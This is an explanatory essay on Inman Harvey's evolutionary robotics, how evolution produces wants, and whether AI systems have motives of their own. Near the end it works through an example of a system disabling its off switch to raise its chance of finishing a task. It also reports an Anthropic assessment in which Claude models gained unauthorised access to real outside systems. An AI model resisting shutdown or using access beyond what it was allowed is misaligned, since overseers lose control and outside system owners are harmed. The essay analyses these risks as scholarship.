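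Quinn and colleagues (2003) evolved teams of identical robots that divided the roles in a joint task among themselves. Every robot had the same controller, so the controller's design could not determine which role a particular robot took. The difference had to come from the robots' positions and their earlier interactions. Of the three experiments, this one gives Harvey the clearest support, although a robot's activations might still differ according to its role once the team had divided the roles.

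### Whose goal is it?

A critic can say that the seeking exists only in the observer's description. Harvey says something similar about beauty, emergence and creativity, which he places "in the eye of the beholder", but he adds that this doesn't make them arbitrary as long as one states who the beholder is. In the same way, an observer chooses the word "seek" for the triangle robot, but that choice doesn't affect whether the robot reaches the triangle from a new starting position.

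However, reliably reaching a target is not enough to count as seeking it. A marble also rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any starting point, and few people would say that it seeks the bottom. Harvey can reply that mentalese properly applies to living things, but then it applies to the robots only by cautious extension.

Froese, who was also at Sussex, argues that a robot's identity as an agent comes from the researcher. In evolutionary robotics the researcher decides beforehand what counts as an individual, and in the dynamical approach the researcher decides which part of the whole system is the agent. A living organism, by contrast, sets its own boundary with the world by continually producing itself.

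This is awkward for Harvey, who used similar reasoning to argue that internal representations exist only relative to an observer's way of dividing a network. If he answers that some ways of separating a robot from its surroundings are better than others, a defender of internal representations can say the same about ways of dividing the robot's brain.

The designer's scoring rule raises a related worry. Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, complains that AI researchers measure intelligence by tasks that the researchers choose and that have no relevance for the agent. Harvey admits that his group chose its scoring rules by thinking in mentalese, but points out that the artificial DNA specifies the network in purely physical terms. He is right that the goal is therefore not one of the robot's components, just as a farmer who breeds cows for milk does not put a wish for milk into the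 cow. But specifying the network physically doesn't make the goal the robot's own, since nothing good or bad happens to the robot when it reaches the triangle.

Evolution may also have contributed less than the word "evolved" suggests. Harvey estimates that it can add at most about one bit of information per generation, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. By that estimate, the final 15 generations supplied no more than 15 bits of what the triangle robot needed. The rest came from the earlier tasks, the hand-picked ancestor and the components the researchers chose.

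Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, gives a reason to relax the ban on mental terms for physical parts. He argues that they can serve as technical terms for inner mechanisms without implying that the mechanism is the mental phenomenon. He describes a robot that Franceschini and colleagues built in 1992 to reach a light while avoiding obstacles. As it moves, it builds a temporary map of the obstacles it has detected and combines this with the direction of the light to choose its next heading.

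One could describe that circuit entirely in voltages, but its purpose would then be hard to see. Harvey's ban, like his objection to homunculi, makes sense for explaining how a mind arises, but it would be a poor rule for robotics in general.

The opacity of evolved networks is a further problem. Cliff and Noble note in *Knowledge-Based Vision and Simple Visual Machines* that representations are difficult to identify in evolved vision systems because there is no operational definition of representation to tell researchers what to look for. Harvey, however, thinks a machine must be complex and opaque before people can attribute free will or creativity to it. For comparison, he cites the worm *C. elegans*, which researchers still only partly understand even though it has only 302 neurons.

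This creates a dilemma for Harvey. The triangle robot's network was small enough to understand, so researchers could show how the robot managed without an inner model. But a network opaque enough to seem creative might contain an inner model that nobody had found.

Harvey separates two senses of "rational". An aeroplane's curves are rational because engineers reasoned about them, while a dolphin's are rational only in the sense that they suit swimming as if someone had designed them. His group's robots are so far rational only in the dolphin's sense, and he calls the experiments on communication and coordination "one very small stepping stone" towards human reasoning. The triangle robot therefore counts against the claim that telling two shapes apart requires an inner model of them, but not against the claim that planning a journey to another city requires one.

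## Whether AI systems have motives of their own

Unlike the triangle robot, a hungry animal that reaches its target gets something it needs. In the 2005 chapter, Harvey traces such needs to Darwinian evolution. He repeats the warning against deriving an "ought" from an "is" (a duty from a fact), but adds that evolution shows how to derive a "want" from an "is". In 2024 he returned to motives, this time in AI, and concluded that present systems have none and that people are to blame for any harm.

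### How evolution produces wants

Harvey's account of how goals arose starts about four billion years ago, with simple creatures whose offspring resembled them imperfectly. Variants that were better at extracting nutrients and avoiding harm tended to leave more offspring. After many generations there were organisms with needs, and with behaviour that tended to satisfy them, although nobody had designed these organisms. Harvey calls survival their primary goal and says that other goals derive from it. For instance, a zebra needs water to live, so it seeks the waterhole, and it benefits from remembering the path.

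The first organisms were single cells, and the cell membrane marked the boundary of what had to survive. Larger organisms had a wider boundary and had to restrain the cells within it, because cells that multiply at the expense of their neighbours, as in cancer, can kill the whole body. It is much less clear what survival would mean for a computer program, which may run as a thousand copies at once.

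However, natural selection favours survival only so far as it helps reproduction. A salmon, for example, may swim upriver to spawn and then die. *Instrumental succession*, a paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, names reproduction as the primary goal that evolution gave humans. Harvey mentions offspring as well as survival, so he can easily adjust his account, but an animal's wants then depend on what helped its ancestors breed, which may not be what keeps the animal alive.

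Sheepdogs complicate Harvey's account further. Shepherds bred dogs that were good at herding, and many sheepdogs now plainly want to herd. That desire is the dog's own, even though shepherds selected for it. Harvey's robots also descend from robots that people selected for a task, so he needs some other way to distinguish the dog from the robot. The obvious candidate is that dogs had bodies to feed and protect before any shepherd bred them.

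### Cybernetic techniques, classical purposes

Harvey (2024), in *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, surveyed about a century of AI and artificial life (ALife), the study of life by building lifelike systems. In the abstract he divides AI techniques, "with a broad brush", into classical and cybernetic camps. Cybernetics is the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. He credits the cybernetic camp with making deep learning possible. Deep learning is the training of many-layered neural networks, and today's language models depend on it. He thinks the results have brought immense benefits but also risks to society.

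Harvey then says that AI researchers have failed to recognise a second division, which concerns how they frame their problems. The classical approach has won almost completely here. Researchers have built tools for people to use, which "have no agency or motivations of their own". A language model therefore uses a cybernetic technique for a classical purpose.

In the chapter, by contrast, Harvey linked tools to the computational approach, which he called unsuitable for autonomous robots. Neural networks have since become very successful tools, so the technique alone can no longer distinguish a tool from an artificial creature.

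But a framing is a fact about the designers. A sheepdog wants to herd even if its shepherd regards it purely as a tool. To show that AI systems lack motives, Harvey needs to point to something about the systems themselves. He seems to have mortality in mind, a word in the paper's subtitle that he used again in the title of "AI, Mortality and Existential Risk", an extended abstract and talk at the 2024 Artificial Life conference.

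### What mortality means for a machine

Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, connect Harvey's use of the word with "mortal computation", a term they trace to a 2022 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. In mortal computation, a program depends so closely on its hardware that nobody can copy it to another machine, and it "dies" when the hardware does. They credit Harvey with introducing the idea to artificial life, where he discussed it in relation to analog computing and evolved hardware.

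An ordinary digital computer is immortal in this sense. Its circuits advance one step at each tick of a clock, by which time every voltage has settled at a level that counts as 0 or 1. The same program therefore runs the same way on two chips despite small physical differences between them. Karelin and colleagues report that Harvey treats this clocking as a condition of immortality.

An analog circuit is not protected against small differences between components. Suppose artificial evolution has tuned a robot's turns to a component that takes 2.1 seconds to discharge. If an engineer copies the design with a component that takes 1.9 seconds, the controller that worked in the original robot may make the copy turn too early and hit the door frame.

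Froese, one of Karelin's co-authors, had connected copying with motives in 2017. If someone can quickly "resurrect" a computational agent without loss of identity, its existence is not precarious, and so nothing can acquire value or meaning for it. Together with Harvey's chapter and abstract, this suggests the following argument:

1. A system has motives of its own only if its own survival is at stake.
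2. Its survival is not at stake if people can stop it, copy it and restart it without loss.
3. People can do this with present AI systems.
4. So present AI systems have no motives of their own.
5. Machines without motives of their own will not set out to take over.
6. So the blame for any harm belongs to the people who use them.

### Must a creature be able to die to want anything?

Being impossible to copy is neither necessary nor sufficient for having wants. If a laboratory could record every detail of a cat and rebuild it after its death, the cat would still be hungry before dinner, because hunger depends on the cat's body and not on the laboratory's records. A porcelain vase wants nothing, even though it is breakable and may be impossible to replace.

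Harvey could answer that the cat has to keep doing things to stay alive, while the vase only has to be left alone. This is a better test, and it is close to what Sims calls "self-concern", a system's tendency to bring about states in which it can continue. But it tests what the system does, which has little to do with whether the system can be copied. A robot that had to find a charging point before its battery ran out would pass to some degree, even if its makers kept a copy of its program.

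Karelin and colleagues question a different step, the claim that present systems are immortal. A large language model can give different answers to the same prompt under the same settings. They trace this partly to rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer keeps three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each sum rounds down to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. When many processors work in parallel, the order of the additions can vary from run to run, and the chaotic dynamics of a deep network can magnify a tiny difference until the output changes. Karelin and colleagues conclude that each run is unrepeatable and to that extent mortal.

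That uses the word very loosely. The weather never repeats itself exactly either, but nothing is at stake for it. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, also remain in a file that anyone with access can copy, so the model is still immortal in Hinton's sense.

Karelin and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which a system's unpredictability must help it adapt to its circumstances. The system fails if removing the randomness would not affect its behaviour. They say only that "perhaps, some LLMs" work this way. They also note that programmers can often make parallel calculations deterministic if they accept slower runs, although this may not be practical for the largest models. If a slower, deterministic version of a model answered just as well, the model would fail the test.

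Harvey may well be right that present AI systems want nothing for themselves, but the better reason to think so is that they have no needs they must keep meeting. The ease of copying them adds little to the argument.

### Can a machine without motives be dangerous?

Other writers share Harvey's impatience with stories of machines that want to survive. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that stories about AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. *Moral zombies* criticises the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that AI systems would develop "basic drives" to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. The paper objects that "drive" suggests a felt urge, whereas an algorithm only does what it was designed to do, sometimes in new and more efficient ways.

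Harvey could accept that objection, but the danger Omohundro described does not depend on felt urges. Suppose a system ranks its plans by their chance of completing a task. It has a 90 per cent chance if it leaves its off switch alone, because someone may switch it off halfway through, and a 99 per cent chance if it disables the switch. It will disable the switch, without any fear of being switched off. The designers can prevent this by subtracting, say, 20 points from any plan that interferes with the switch. Disabling the switch then scores 79 against 90, so the system leaves it alone.

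*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point in general terms. Staying in operation can help a system achieve its final goals even when it is not one of them, although this depends on the system and its constraints, and not every capable AI must seek power. Harvey's account of wants covers only the opposite case, in which an animal's other goals derive from its goal of surviving. For the system with the off switch, survival is a goal only because it serves the task.

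*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports a critic's suggestion that designers can avoid such drives by not giving machines autonomy or animal-like goals, or by giving them limited, selfless goals. The survey replies that an AI with clear, selfless "motivations" can still do harm. Harvey's whirling robots support this reply in a small way, because they had no motives of their own but still did something nobody wanted.

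*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, describes a more serious example. During security exercises, several of Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems after a configuration error left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had acted recklessly and shown bias in reasoning about whether the systems were real, but it found no evidence that they had goals beyond the assigned task.

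Harvey could fairly reply that people set the task, ran the models without the usual safeguards and made the configuration error. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But it also faults the models' behaviour, and in a simulated version of one incident, two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often. How a model carries out its task therefore affects the danger, even if the model has no motives of its own.

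Harvey ends his abstract by saying that "the robots could not care less", which he means as a reason not to fear a robot takeover. The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew a more worrying conclusion from a similar thought. *Why Build a Robot With Artificial Consciousness?* reports his argument that an artificial consciousness without human vulnerability and mortality would be indifferent to human values. It replies that such a mind need not conflict with people, and might think about the welfare of many generations because a human lifespan would not limit its imagination. That is possible, but on Harvey's view it is hard to see why a machine with nothing at stake would care about future generations either.

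### Who is to blame

Harvey says the risks may be blamed "exclusively on human users". He has a good case that people should not blame the machine, since blame makes little sense for something that cannot care what it does, but this does not show that the users are at fault. In the Anthropic incidents, an outside partner had built the evaluations in which the configuration error occurred, and Anthropic had trained the models. Harvey's claim is more plausible if "users" includes everyone who builds, tests or deploys a system.

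Deciding whom to blame also does little to measure the risk. After a dam collapses, nobody blames the concrete, but engineers still need to find out why the dam failed and whether others will fail in the same way.

### Building machines that can die

Harvey's reassurance applies only to tools, and some researchers want to build machines that are not tools. He wrote in the chapter that the Sussex group's artificial creatures should "do their own thing", without an experimenter adjusting their insides. Ororbia and Friston (2023) go further and treat mortality as part of a theoretical foundation for sentient behaviour. They describe a mortal system by its Markov blanket, the statistical boundary through which its inside and its surroundings influence each other. They hope the theory will help people build new kinds of neural network.

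The annual artificial life conference, ALIFE (2025), held a workshop on mortal agents. Its organisers linked the subject to the field's long interest in survival, including work on homeostatic adaptation such as Di Paolo's robot. They also pointed out that every robot eventually stops working, whether it is a research tool, a work of art or a consumer product such as the robot dog aibo. *Mortal Machines* (2025), a short paper for the workshop, discusses what death could mean for a process that people can copy, pause, reset or erase.

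Hossaini, in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, agrees with Harvey that current systems pursue only goals that come from outside them. Living things, by contrast, use energy from their environment to maintain and reproduce themselves. Hossaini argues that the more plausible and immediate threat is a digital system that acquires this kind of agency. Such a system, he says, would not need high intelligence to be dangerous. If Harvey is right that wants come from the need to survive, researchers who give machines that need may also give them motives of their own.
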